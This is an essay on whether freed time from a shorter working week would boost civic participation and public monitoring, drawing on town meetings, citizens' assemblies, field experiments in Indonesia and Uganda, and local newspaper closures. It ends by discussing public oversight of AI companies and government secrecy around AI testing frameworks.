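Attendance figures also overstate how many people stay until the end. At 10:15 p.m. during Hinesburg's 1992 meeting, 171 people took part in a standing vote. Half an hour later, 73 were left. In Maidstone, a remote town on the New Hampshire border, the count in 1996 fell from 51 people near the start to 14 just before the end. The school meeting had the smallest audience because it came last, after the election of town officers.

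This is better evidence that time, or at least people's willingness to spend it, is scarce. The people who left had overcome every other barrier, including indifference. Having Tuesday off would have let some of them stay if they had to be up for work the next morning, but would have made no difference if they were simply bored. If more people stayed, public oversight would probably benefit, because awkward questions about accounts often come up late.

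Shelburne allows a comparison between a long commitment and a short one. On a Monday evening in 1992, about 130 people attended a meeting where residents could question the town's budget. On Tuesday, 1,290 people, about ten times as many, voted on it at the fire station, which was open from seven in the morning until seven at night. These figures don't show how many of the other roughly 1,160 people had no free evening and how many had one but preferred to spend it at home.

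### Moving the hearing online

Planning boards allow a closer test, because during the pandemic they removed one of the obstacles to attending meetings without changing the meetings' purpose. When a developer in Massachusetts wants to build more than one home, a local board usually has to hold a hearing where residents can speak. Many towns record the name and address of everyone who does. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) matched thousands of these comments to the voter file. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, to be male, to be long-established residents, to own their homes and to vote in local elections.

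Someone who wants to speak at one of these hearings may have to find a babysitter, travel to the town hall and sit through an hour or more of other business. When the hearings moved online in 2020, people could wait their turn at home. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis in the same area with 798 people who spoke at online hearings between March and September 2020. Compared with voters in general, the share of homeowners among these speakers was 25 percentage points higher, the share over 50 was 22 points higher, and the share who were white was 13 points higher. These gaps were similar to those at in-person hearings.

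The views that boards heard hardly changed either. Thirteen percent of online speakers supported the new housing and 61 percent opposed it, while 14 percent of speakers at the earlier hearings had supported it. All the demographic comparisons are with registered voters. The file excludes people who are not registered, so the gap between the speakers and all residents of these towns is probably wider.

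The pandemic was a poor time for this test. The people missing from the hearings, particularly renters, younger families, and Black and Hispanic residents, were also those it hit hardest, and parents had children at home all day. Many residents may not have known they could take part online. Some projects had been under discussion for months, so their opponents were already organised. Einstein and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that an online hearing can still last three hours. The study is therefore a better test of whether travelling to meetings keeps people away than of whether the length of meetings does.

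Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, studied local governments that stopped letting people take part remotely. Fewer people spoke afterward, but there was no clear change in the kinds of people who spoke.

Convenience did matter, since some people spoke only when they could do it from home, but they seem to have been similar to those who would have spoken anyway. If freed time works like saved travel, a shorter working week could increase the number of speakers without much changing what sort of people speak.

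Both studies count speakers, but people can also follow a meeting without saying anything, and researchers who rely on minutes will miss them. Marie Thomas, a civic activist in Richmond, Vermont, suggested to Seven Days that local television showed so many government meetings that many people no longer felt the need to go. Residents who only watch have at least begun the first part of oversight, which is finding out what the council is doing.

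Middlesex, another Vermont town, began letting people join its town meeting remotely in 2008. Volunteers visited those who were interested, tested their internet connections and offered free computers, but nobody asked for one, according to the Vermont Secretary of State's *Act 133 Report* (2026). The working group behind the report agreed that remote attendance would make meetings more accessible, but split evenly over whether towns should offer it to everyone. Opponents worried about checking voters' identities, and some feared that fewer people would come in person.

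### When a meeting has no vote

The power to make decisions may draw people to meetings more than convenience does. In 2021, during the pandemic, many Vermont towns decided their budgets by ballot and held separate information meetings, where residents could ask questions but not vote. In Middlesex, attendance fell to 1.4 percent, from 10.5 percent at the town meeting two years before. In Johnson, it fell from 5.3 percent to 0.3 percent. University of Vermont figures show that attendance fell by more than half in many towns.

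Fear of infection presumably kept some people away from in-person meetings, so the figures exaggerate the effect of removing the vote. Still, they fit the view of Susan Clark, who moderates the Middlesex meeting and co-wrote a book with Bryan about town meetings. "People will come to meetings that have power," she says in *Post-pandemic, more Vermonters are voting by Australian ballot for Town Meeting*, by Mollie Nicholson and Emily Rodin.

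That is a problem for oversight, because information meetings are where residents can ask questions and officials have to explain a padded contract. If people come only when they can vote, a town that moves its votes from meetings to the ballot box may have fewer people questioning officials, even if more people vote.

Jericho has tried to keep both. It now decides its budget by ballot in March, but in January it holds a hearing at which residents propose amendments and take an advisory vote, which the town's board has promised to honour. The town provides childcare and a spaghetti dinner, which remove two practical obstacles for parents, and the board's promise gives them a reason to come. Since the town introduced these measures together, a change in attendance could not show which of them mattered. Holding the hearing in January also means that residents have to examine the budget without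 all the figures, because details of some funding requests appear only in the town's annual report, which is published later.

### Three in a hundred

Citizens' assemblies try to reach beyond the people who usually take part by choosing members at random. Organisers invite a large sample, then usually select from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. But usually well below 10 percent of those invited have accepted in the first round, according to *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*. In two Belgian assemblies, the G1000 and the G100, under 3 percent accepted, as Jacquet reports in *Preferences for Deliberative Democracy*.

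Refusals distort an assembly even when the invitations are random. Suppose a tenth of the population is keen on politics, and 12 percent of them accept, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Overall, 3 percent accept, and keen people make up 40 percent of that group. Organisers can correct for age and education afterwards because they know the population's make-up, but correcting for enthusiasm is harder.

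If a four-day week made both groups 50 percent more likely to accept, acceptance would rise to 18 percent among the keen and 3 percent among the rest, or 4.5 percent overall. Keen people would still be 40 percent of the volunteers. Extra time would make the pool more representative only if it raised acceptance proportionally more among people who are not interested in politics, and their reasons for refusing make that doubtful.

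Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, found six kinds of reason why people turned down invitations to three Belgian assemblies held between 2011 and 2014. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a shorter working week would change.

| Reason for refusing | What it amounts to | Would a free day help? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of schedule | The dates clash with something else | Often, if the clash is with work |
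| Concentration on private life | Family, friends and work come first | Perhaps, if work had been crowding out the rest |
| Internal political inefficacy | "I'm not competent to discuss this" | No |
| Avoidance of public meetings | Discomfort with that kind of gathering | No |
| Political alienation | Rejection of politics or politicians | No |
| Lack of impact | The assembly will not change anything | No |

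Only one of the six reasons is directly about time. A few dozen interviews can show what kinds of reason exist but not how common each one is, so the share of refusals due to time remains unknown. Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), a summary on a blog about choosing citizens by lottery, puts the number of interviews at 34. People willing to be interviewed about refusing an invitation may also be less alienated than those who threw the letter away. A clash of dates is also not quite a shortage of time, since someone with three free days a week may still have a family wedding on the day of the assembly.

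*Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* cites research finding that people with less spare time are less likely to attend, as are people with less education or money, fewer skills or weaker interest in politics. These disadvantages often go together, and a shorter working week would remove only the lack of time.

The last reason in the table, that politicians will ignore the assembly's advice, is the closest to the evidence from Vermont. Belgians who expect this and Vermonters who skip a meeting without a vote may both be making a sensible decision about how to spend their free time. The evidence on public monitoring bears on whether such bodies change what officials do.

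### Paying people to come

Payment could help people who would lose wages by attending, and it shows everyone else that the organisers value their time. Austria's Good Council for Redistribution, which brought residents together in 2024 to decide how to give away €25 million of an heiress's fortune, paid its members unusually well. In *Participation in the Good Council*, Haselmayer (2025) doubts that public authorities could justify paying as much. Haselmayer also questions whether the usual payments are fair to participants, but notes that people take part for many reasons and that organisers might reach under-represented groups more cheaply by emphasising different aspects of an assembly to each.

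The council can't show how much pay affects who turns up, because it offered members two rare things together, good pay and a real fortune to distribute with no minister to overrule them. A fair test would be to send randomly chosen people different invitations to the same assembly, some promising payment, some childcare and some neither.

Payment also makes assemblies weaker evidence about free time, because a member who earns a day's wage for a day's discussion, like a paid Athenian juror, is not giving up free time. If payment worked well, it would suggest that a society wanting more participation should pay people for the hours it needs instead of shortening everyone's working week.

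Leave from work is a more modest version of the same idea. Vermont law already allows most employees to take unpaid leave for their town meeting if they give notice and their employer can manage without them. Attendance is still low, but unpaid leave is less useful to a cashier who needs the day's pay than to a salaried manager, so the low turnout is weak evidence of what *paid* leave would do.

### The duty nobody can decline

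Jury service goes further than any of these arrangements. In the United States, courts summon people at random and can punish those who ignore the summons. Federal law forbids employers to dismiss permanent employees for serving on a federal jury, although it generally does not require employers to pay them for the time. Courts excuse people for whom serving would be a serious hardship, but juries still include many people who would never volunteer for an assembly.

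Jury service is compulsory, and the court releases jurors from work on the days it needs them, so people serve even if they have little free time or interest in the law. Because compulsion overcomes both reluctance and lack of time, juries can't be used to measure how much each keeps people away from other civic activities. They do show that ordinary people can be made to spend days examining evidence without everyone first getting more leisure. Requiring people to audit council accounts would be a much greater imposition than inviting them to a meeting, and reluctant auditors might do the job badly.

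### Voting by post

Saving voters a few minutes could raise turnout more than giving them a free day. In 2025, seven Vermont towns and cities mailed ballots for their annual meetings to every active voter. Nicholson and Rodin report that turnout averaged 36 percent, ranging from 34 percent in Burlington to 50 percent in Strafford. That is far above attendance at most town meetings, though the seven places chose to mail ballots and may differ from the rest of the state.

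Einstein and colleagues cite several studies in which postal voting raised turnout, including one on Colorado that found it also made turnout less unequal. They cite other research in which election-day registration narrowed the gaps between groups, while early voting, which gives people more days to choose from, may have widened them. Campaigns that remind people to vote can also widen the gaps if they work best on people already likely to vote.

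These differences make sense if each reform helps the people held back by the obstacle it removes. Someone who forgot to register after moving house last month may be poor and interested in the election. Someone who would vote if there were more days to do it is probably busy and already in the habit of voting. A shorter working week seems closer to early voting than to election-day registration, since it also gives people more opportunities to vote without telling them about the election or registering them. A ballot sent by post gives people an opportunity to vote and also reminds them about the election.

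### More hours from the same people

The studies of shorter working hours in France and Denmark, and of retirement in England and Ireland, suggest that much of the extra civic activity comes from people who already take part. The same pattern at public meetings would change who gets heard.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 regulars each go to four public meetings a year, and the other 900 people each go to one every ten years. The regulars account for 400 of the 490 attendances in a year, or 82 percent. After a cut in working hours, the regulars each go to six meetings a year and the others go as often as before. Total attendance rises by 41 percent, but the regulars' share also rises, to 87 percent. If the other 900 people had accounted for the 200 extra attendances instead, the regulars' share would have fallen to 58 percent.

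The difference matters because regulars want different things from occasional speakers. Einstein and colleagues found that people in Massachusetts who commented often at online planning hearings were significantly less likely to support new housing than people who commented rarely. Homeowners were also less likely than others to speak in favour. If freed time allowed the most frequent speakers to attend twice as many hearings, boards would hear more opposition even if nobody in the town had changed their mind. Renters hoping to move into the new flats might also have gained a free day, but many would live elsewhere and have no reason to know about the hearing.

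A narrow group of participants is less of a problem for oversight in one respect, because a single retired accountant who reads every contract can protect a whole town from fraud. But volunteers also choose what to look at. Homeowners with time to spare are likely to notice a badly drafted planning permit on their own street long before they notice that the council has stopped inspecting rented flats. Equality by Lot relays a similar warning about assemblies, that taking the time to deliberate could set participants apart from other citizens as a new elite.

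Attendance can be broad without extra free time. At half past eleven on a cold working Tuesday morning in 1974, 94 of Newark's 130 registered voters were at the town meeting, the highest share Bryan's students ever counted. Larger places can't copy Newark's size, but they can give real decisions to neighbourhoods or to small groups chosen by lottery. A free day would be more useful to people who could spend it taking part in those decisions.

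## Whether public monitoring works

Attending a meeting counts as oversight only if it can affect what officials do. Researchers have tested whether public monitoring has this effect in field experiments, randomly choosing which villages, clinics or schools get more of it. Random selection makes this evidence stronger than most of the evidence on free time, though nearly all the experiments took place in poorer countries.

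### Patrols and alarms

Monitoring does not have to take much of most people's time. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In a *police patrol*, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. With a *fire alarm*, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain when something goes wrong. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as centralised, direct and costly. Alarms take less work for Congress because people who already deal with the agency do most of the watching.

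Schudson (1998) made a similar argument about citizens in *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, a talk at MIT. He thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to be well informed about everything. His "monitorial citizen" scans the headlines and acts when something looks wrong, like a parent at a swimming pool who seems idle but is ready to jump in. Schudson also pointed out that people rely on dairies and government inspectors instead of pasteurising their own milk, and he thought democracy needed experts and institutions in the same way.

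Suppose a town has 5,000 adults. If each spent twenty hours a year studying the council's accounts, they would spend 100,000 hours in total, mostly repeating one another's work. Suppose instead that the town has one full-time auditor and one full-time reporter, who together work 3,600 hours a year, and that each resident spends five minutes a week on local headlines. When the reporter finds a padded contract, 200 residents go to a two-hour meeting about it. This takes about 25,700 hours, roughly a quarter as many, and most residents spend only five minutes a week.

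People with full-time jobs can usually find five minutes, so a four-day week would add little to this system. It depends much more on money for the auditor and the reporter, or on a few skilled volunteers with many hours to spare. It also misses problems that residents can't see, such as a builder putting too little gravel under a road.

### Gravel in Java

Benjamin Olken's study of television used estimates of the money missing from Indonesian road projects. He had collected those estimates in an experiment on this problem. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800 per village.

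Before building began, some villages learned that government auditors would definitely inspect their project and read out the findings at a village meeting. The usual chance of an inspection was 4 percent. In other villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to each of three meetings where the people in charge of the road had to account for their spending. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the team summarised the answers at the meeting.

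To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows away, so they also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

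The promise of an audit cut the missing share of spending from 27.7 to 19.2 percent. The invitations drew about 15 more people to each meeting, a rise of roughly 40 percent, but missing spending fell by an estimated two or three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The larger meetings were more likely to discuss corruption, but only about 3 percent of all meetings led to serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier.

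The invitations reduced the theft of wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up a much larger part of the budget. Free riding explains this difference better than the possibility that wages are easier for villagers to check. A labourer who recovers stolen pay keeps it, while the whole village shares the benefit of a better road. Olken's household survey also suggested that people knew more about overpriced materials than about missing wages.

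The effect of the comment forms also depended on who distributed them. Missing spending fell by about 5 to 9 percentage points when schools sent the forms home with children, though not every estimate was statistically significant. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads seem to have chosen people who were likely to comment favourably on the project.

The audits had weaknesses too. Auditors found violations in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the paid work to relatives. Even so, an audit reduced theft by about $468, more than its cost of about $335.

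Olken's averages may obscure cases where monitoring by ordinary villagers worked. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data in *Monitoring Corruption*, which shares its main title with Olken's paper, and compared villages with and without a promised audit. The table shows the average share of spending that went missing. Its second row covers villages where schools distributed the invitations, with or without comment forms.

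| | No audit promised | Audit promised |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

The invitations worked almost as well as an audit in villages where no audit was coming, but added nothing where one was. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that people in audited villages were less likely to attend meetings and speak at them, perhaps because they thought the auditors would do the job. Each group had only about a hundred villages, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. If the pattern is real, extra participation is most useful where no professional is checking, and participation can fall when one arrives.

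### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Public monitoring should work better for clinics than for roads, because patients see the service themselves and have a personal reason to want it to improve. In 2004, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began an experiment with 50 rural clinics in Uganda. About half the clinics' staff were absent on a typical day. For 25 of the clinics, staff and local residents discussed a report card on the clinic's performance and agreed on a plan to improve it.

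*Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) reports that after one year, deaths among children under five were 26 percent lower than in the comparison communities, and clinics treated 20 percent more outpatients. More than four years after the project began, with very little follow-up, these deaths were still 23 percent lower.

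In 2007 the researchers added 25 more clinics and held similar meetings at 13 of them, without report cards. As many people attended as at the meetings with report cards, and they agreed on as many actions, but care and health hardly changed. Communities without report cards mostly asked governments and charities for more money and supplies, while those with report cards concentrated on absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, which the clinic could change. The second trial was small and was likely to detect a fall in child deaths only if the fall was about 40 percent or more. But for several outcomes, including infant deaths, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues could rule out that the two programmes had equal effects.

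Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) then copied the original design as closely as possible in a much larger trial, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* They studied 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households from 2014. Facilitators presented report cards at community meetings that averaged 100 people, helped residents and staff write a "social contract", and returned every six months to check progress.

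Twenty months later, the programme had made no detectable difference to child deaths, clinic use, or how closely residents monitored the staff. Raffler and colleagues had enough data to rule out an increase in monitoring of more than about 0.06 standard deviations. Quality of care rose slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, and clinics were less likely to run out of important drugs. Residents were not putting more pressure on staff, so the staff were probably reacting to the programme itself. Care improved almost twice as much where local health officials, who can discipline staff, came to the meetings. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, so those places may have differed in other ways.

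Raffler and colleagues think the first trial succeeded partly because health was much worse in 2004. They compare six similar trials. The table leaves out one in India because their paper is inconsistent about whether that trial reduced child deaths.

| Country and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births at the start | More pressure from citizens | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
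|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the original trial found that citizens put more pressure on staff. In Sierra Leone, lives were probably saved because more people went to the clinic, not because citizens oversaw the staff. The original trial's result may also be due to luck, since small trials are more likely than large ones to produce big effects by chance. The four-year follow-up is not an independent check, because it covered the same 50 communities.

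The later Ugandan trial gives less reason than the earlier one to expect that free time will produce oversight. An average of 100 people per community found time to attend a meeting about their clinic, but residents did not monitor the clinic more closely afterward.

### Volunteers who would rather teach

Villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh have education committees that let parents help supervise the local school. In *Pitfalls of Participatory Programs*, Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2008) tested whether meetings and information could make these committees more active. In some villages, parents also learned a simple way to test children's reading and discussed the results. According to Raffler and colleagues, about 108 adults came to the meetings in a typical village of 360 households, but fewer than 7 percent of households in these villages had heard of the committees. Parents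 did not become more involved in running the schools, and teachers did not work harder.

Another version of the programme trained local volunteers to hold reading classes outside school. Young people signed up to teach, and children who attended became much better readers. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the study as showing that monitoring failed but volunteer teaching worked.

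So at least some villagers had spare time and cared about education. They were willing to spend it teaching children, where they could see the results, but not supervising teachers. This is what Olson's argument about free riding would predict.

### Voters and forests

Single trials often disagree, so the research network EGAP organised groups of coordinated trials called Metaketas. In each, teams in several countries test similar programmes and agree in advance how to combine the results. The first Metaketa gave voters information about how their politicians had performed, in countries including Benin, Brazil, Mexico and Uganda. In *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (2019), Thad Dunning and colleagues found no overall effect on whether people voted or whom they voted for.

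A later Metaketa had better results. It helped communities in six countries monitor shared natural resources, such as forests and groundwater. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts*, compared 400 communities that received this help with 347 that did not. Most of the 400 monitored regularly for a year. Use of the resources fell modestly, and people knew more about the condition of the resources.

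This is good evidence that ordinary people will keep up regular monitoring if someone helps them organise it. But a villager can walk to a forest and see the stumps, and the person cutting the trees is often a neighbour. Monitoring a government department takes different skills and may mean confronting someone with much more power.

### Answers and penalties

Four conditions help explain when monitoring works: people have information they can use, they have a standard to judge it by, someone is obliged to respond, and there is a penalty for failing to improve.

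The Ugandan meetings without report cards lacked the first two. In Pakistan, parents received their own children's test results alongside those of every school in the village, and scores rose, according to Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues. But a clinic may do worse than the district average because its staff are lazy or because the government delivers drugs late. Patients can't easily tell which, and Raffler and colleagues expect staff to blame the government either way.

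Buntaine and Daniels observe in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* that citizens are well placed to notice poor performance, while public institutions are better placed to punish it. Some successful programmes combined citizen monitoring with institutional power. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues describe a Kenyan project that trained school committees to assess teachers on short contracts and gave them a say in whether to renew those contracts. Pupils learned significantly more. In another study that Raffler and colleagues cite, Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch circulated information about the performance of Ugandan politicians. The politicians did better work afterward, but only in competitive constituencies, where voters might remove them.

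These conditions don't explain every result. The two large Ugandan clinic programmes had nearly the same design but very different results. The first seems to have worked even though the committees that linked clinics to residents had no power to discipline staff. Embarrassment in front of neighbours may have been enough of a penalty. In Java, road builders could not collect their next instalment until a village meeting had approved their accounts, but villagers seldom used their power to withhold approval. Voters in the first Metaketa also had a power, since they could vote incumbents out.

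Someone has to turn a council's ledgers into a page that neighbours can understand, and more free time could help with that. One capable volunteer could do this for a whole town. But the work would achieve little if the council could ignore it, and more free time would not create a penalty or oblige anyone to respond.

### When a newspaper closes

The results of these experiments may not apply to richer countries. In a survey at the time of the second clinic trial, only 14 percent of Ugandans thought their politicians often or always tried to listen to people like them. A resident of Denmark or Ohio who reports a problem can usually turn to independent courts, professional auditors and an opposition party that wants to win the next election. But the comparison of clinic trials suggests that monitoring achieves less where services are already better.

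Randomised trials of public monitoring are rare in rich countries, but the decline of local newspapers provides a kind of natural experiment. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that after an American local newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. On a $10 million loan, a rise of 0.1 points costs taxpayers $10,000 a year. Governments' wage bills and deficits also grew. Borrowing costs probably rose because lenders trusted these governments less once no reporter was watching them.

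Newspapers often close in places that are already in decline, which could also worry lenders, though the researchers concluded that local economic conditions did not explain the result. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), James Snyder and David Strömberg avoided this problem by comparing congressional districts according to how closely their boundaries matched newspaper markets. A newspaper covers a representative closely when the district fits within its market, but gives less attention to one whose district straddles several markets. Voters in the poorly covered districts knew less about their representatives, who did less work for their constituents and secured less federal money for them.

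The *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007. In *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013), Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido found that in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on the *Post* most, fewer people ran for local office the next year, incumbents were more likely to win and turnout fell. The estimates are imprecise because they are based on one newspaper and a small number of elections. These changes occurred even though the surviving daily, the *Enquirer*, had increased its coverage of those suburbs at least for a while.

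Residents had as much free time after these closures as before. But they lost a few paid reporters who had attended council meetings for them, and so they also lost the headlines that Schudson's monitorial citizens are supposed to scan. Jones and West (2025) argue in *Post-Newspaper Democracy and the Rise of Communicative Citizenship* that America's commercial news media can no longer produce the informed citizens that democracy needs.

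From 2010, ministers pressed councils in England to publish every payment over £500, hoping that "armchair auditors" would check the figures at home. Ben Worthy (2015), in *The Impact of Open Data in the UK*, found that the data led to some accountability but that few people used them. People could read the data without travelling or taking a weekday off. English voters can also inspect their council's accounts each year and, if they find something like a padded contract, file a formal objection with its auditor, who must decide whether to investigate.

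## What this means for public oversight of AI

English voters can inspect their council's accounts, but people rarely have a similar right with AI companies, because the most important records belong to private firms or to governments that keep them secret. The public can influence decisions about AI in other ways, most of which take little time.

### From one vote to three weekends

The table gives an example of each main form of public involvement. The times are rough estimates.

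| Form | Example | Who took part | Time per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Georgia's Public Service Commission, 2025 | About 1.5 million voters | Under an hour, plus any reading | Two commissioners lost their seats |
| Public hearing | Data centre in Tucson, Arizona, 2025 | Hundreds of residents | One or more evenings | The council said no, and the developer carried on outside the city |
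| Government consultation | AI and copyright in Britain, 2024–25 | More than 11,500 respondents | Minutes to days | Ministers backed away from their preferred option |
| Citizens' assembly | Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | Three weekends | Advice to European leaders |
| Company consultation | OpenAI on how its models should behave, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | One survey | OpenAI adopted some suggestions and rejected others |

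Georgia's commission regulates the state's largest electricity company. The two winning challengers campaigned against rising bills, which they linked partly to data centres. Voters needed less than an hour to remove two officials, but they were judging electricity prices and had no say over how the AI systems inside those data centres behave.

A vote for Congress is an even weaker measure of a voter's views on AI, because it also reflects their views on taxes, immigration and every other issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties raised AI before the November 2026 midterm elections. But the issue swayed few results beyond some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

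Ballot measures put a single question to voters, so their results are easier to interpret, but getting a measure onto the ballot takes a lot of time. In California, a measure to change an ordinary law needed about 546,000 signatures in 2026. Volunteers collecting twelve an hour would need about 45,000 hours, so sponsors usually pay people to do it.

Hearings on data centres have had more visible effects. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to annex the land for a large project, and the developer then redesigned the project so it wouldn't need the city's water. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects delayed or stopped amid local opposition between late March and June 2025. Residents have this influence because a data centre needs land, water and permits, but an AI company doesn't need a council's permission to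 train or release a model.

Britain's government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Only 3 percent of those who answered its online questionnaire supported the idea. Musicians, writers and publishers had a lot to lose and were already organised, and Olson would expect people to act under those conditions. In the United States, the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan in early 2025 and received 10,068 comments, about one for every 26,000 adults. The plan came out that July, but it is hard to tell from reading it what the comments changed.

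OpenAI asked participants to rank possible answers from a model, then compared their rankings with its published description of how its models should behave. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used an AI to interview a larger group, about 81,000 of its users, about their hopes and fears. Neither exercise was public oversight, because the companies chose the questions and participants could not impose consequences, though both may have improved the companies' products. The literature review *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* describes something similar in cities. It found that many articles treated participation mainly as a reason for cities to adopt AI, with citizens as satisfied users.

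Lack of time explains little of the low participation in the quicker activities. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them real online petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Signing takes a minute or two, so most of the others must have lost interest or disliked putting their names on a public website. But some people with jobs and children would need time off to attend an assembly for three weekends.

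### Seven pages

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models by its deadline of 1 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

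The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The framework itself is seven pages long (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

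Most people could read the seven-page document in fifteen minutes, but the administration will not let them see it. Working fewer hours would not change that. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. Some secrecy may be justified, because details of how testers look for weaknesses could help attackers. That argument is weaker for the names of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal basis for the framework, which Protect Democracy also requested.

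Companies also keep secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

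METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than not knowing that anything was left out, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence means.

An earlier episode shows why the missing details matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. Anyone with both versions could notice the difference in a few minutes, but the public had only one.

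Elected representatives have not had full access either. The House of Commons business committee invited four AI companies to give evidence in October 2026. Its planned questions included whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). His committee can order people to produce documents, but its power to punish a refusal is largely untested.

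METR's staff put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At forty hours a week, that is 1,100 hours. If a four-day week gave each worker nine extra minutes a week of religion and volunteering, as the American diaries suggest, about 7,300 workers would together gain that many hours every week. A large country has plenty of spare hours for this work, but people with the training to do it and permission to enter the AI company's building are much scarcer.

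### What a lay person can judge

People can judge some important questions about AI without technical training, such as whether someone has a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a senior role for Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Clifford planned to keep both roles. Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided to step down as ARIA's chair two days after that. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that officials had already agreed safeguards in August that would have let him stay. The timing doesn't prove that her letter changed his mind.

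Lay people can also judge whether a company has kept a promise, whether a town should give up water for a data centre, and how a chatbot should talk to children. They are entitled to decide how much risk they will accept in return for faster medical research, because expertise doesn't settle what people should value. For each of these decisions they need relevant facts and a few hours to discuss them, which a citizens' assembly provides.

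Estimating how fast AI is improving is much harder. METR's main estimate was that scores on a broad index of ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Choosing between these figures takes years of training. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. A careful reader without training might have noticed the small sample, but probably would not have raised METR's other objection, that people answer such surveys unreliably.

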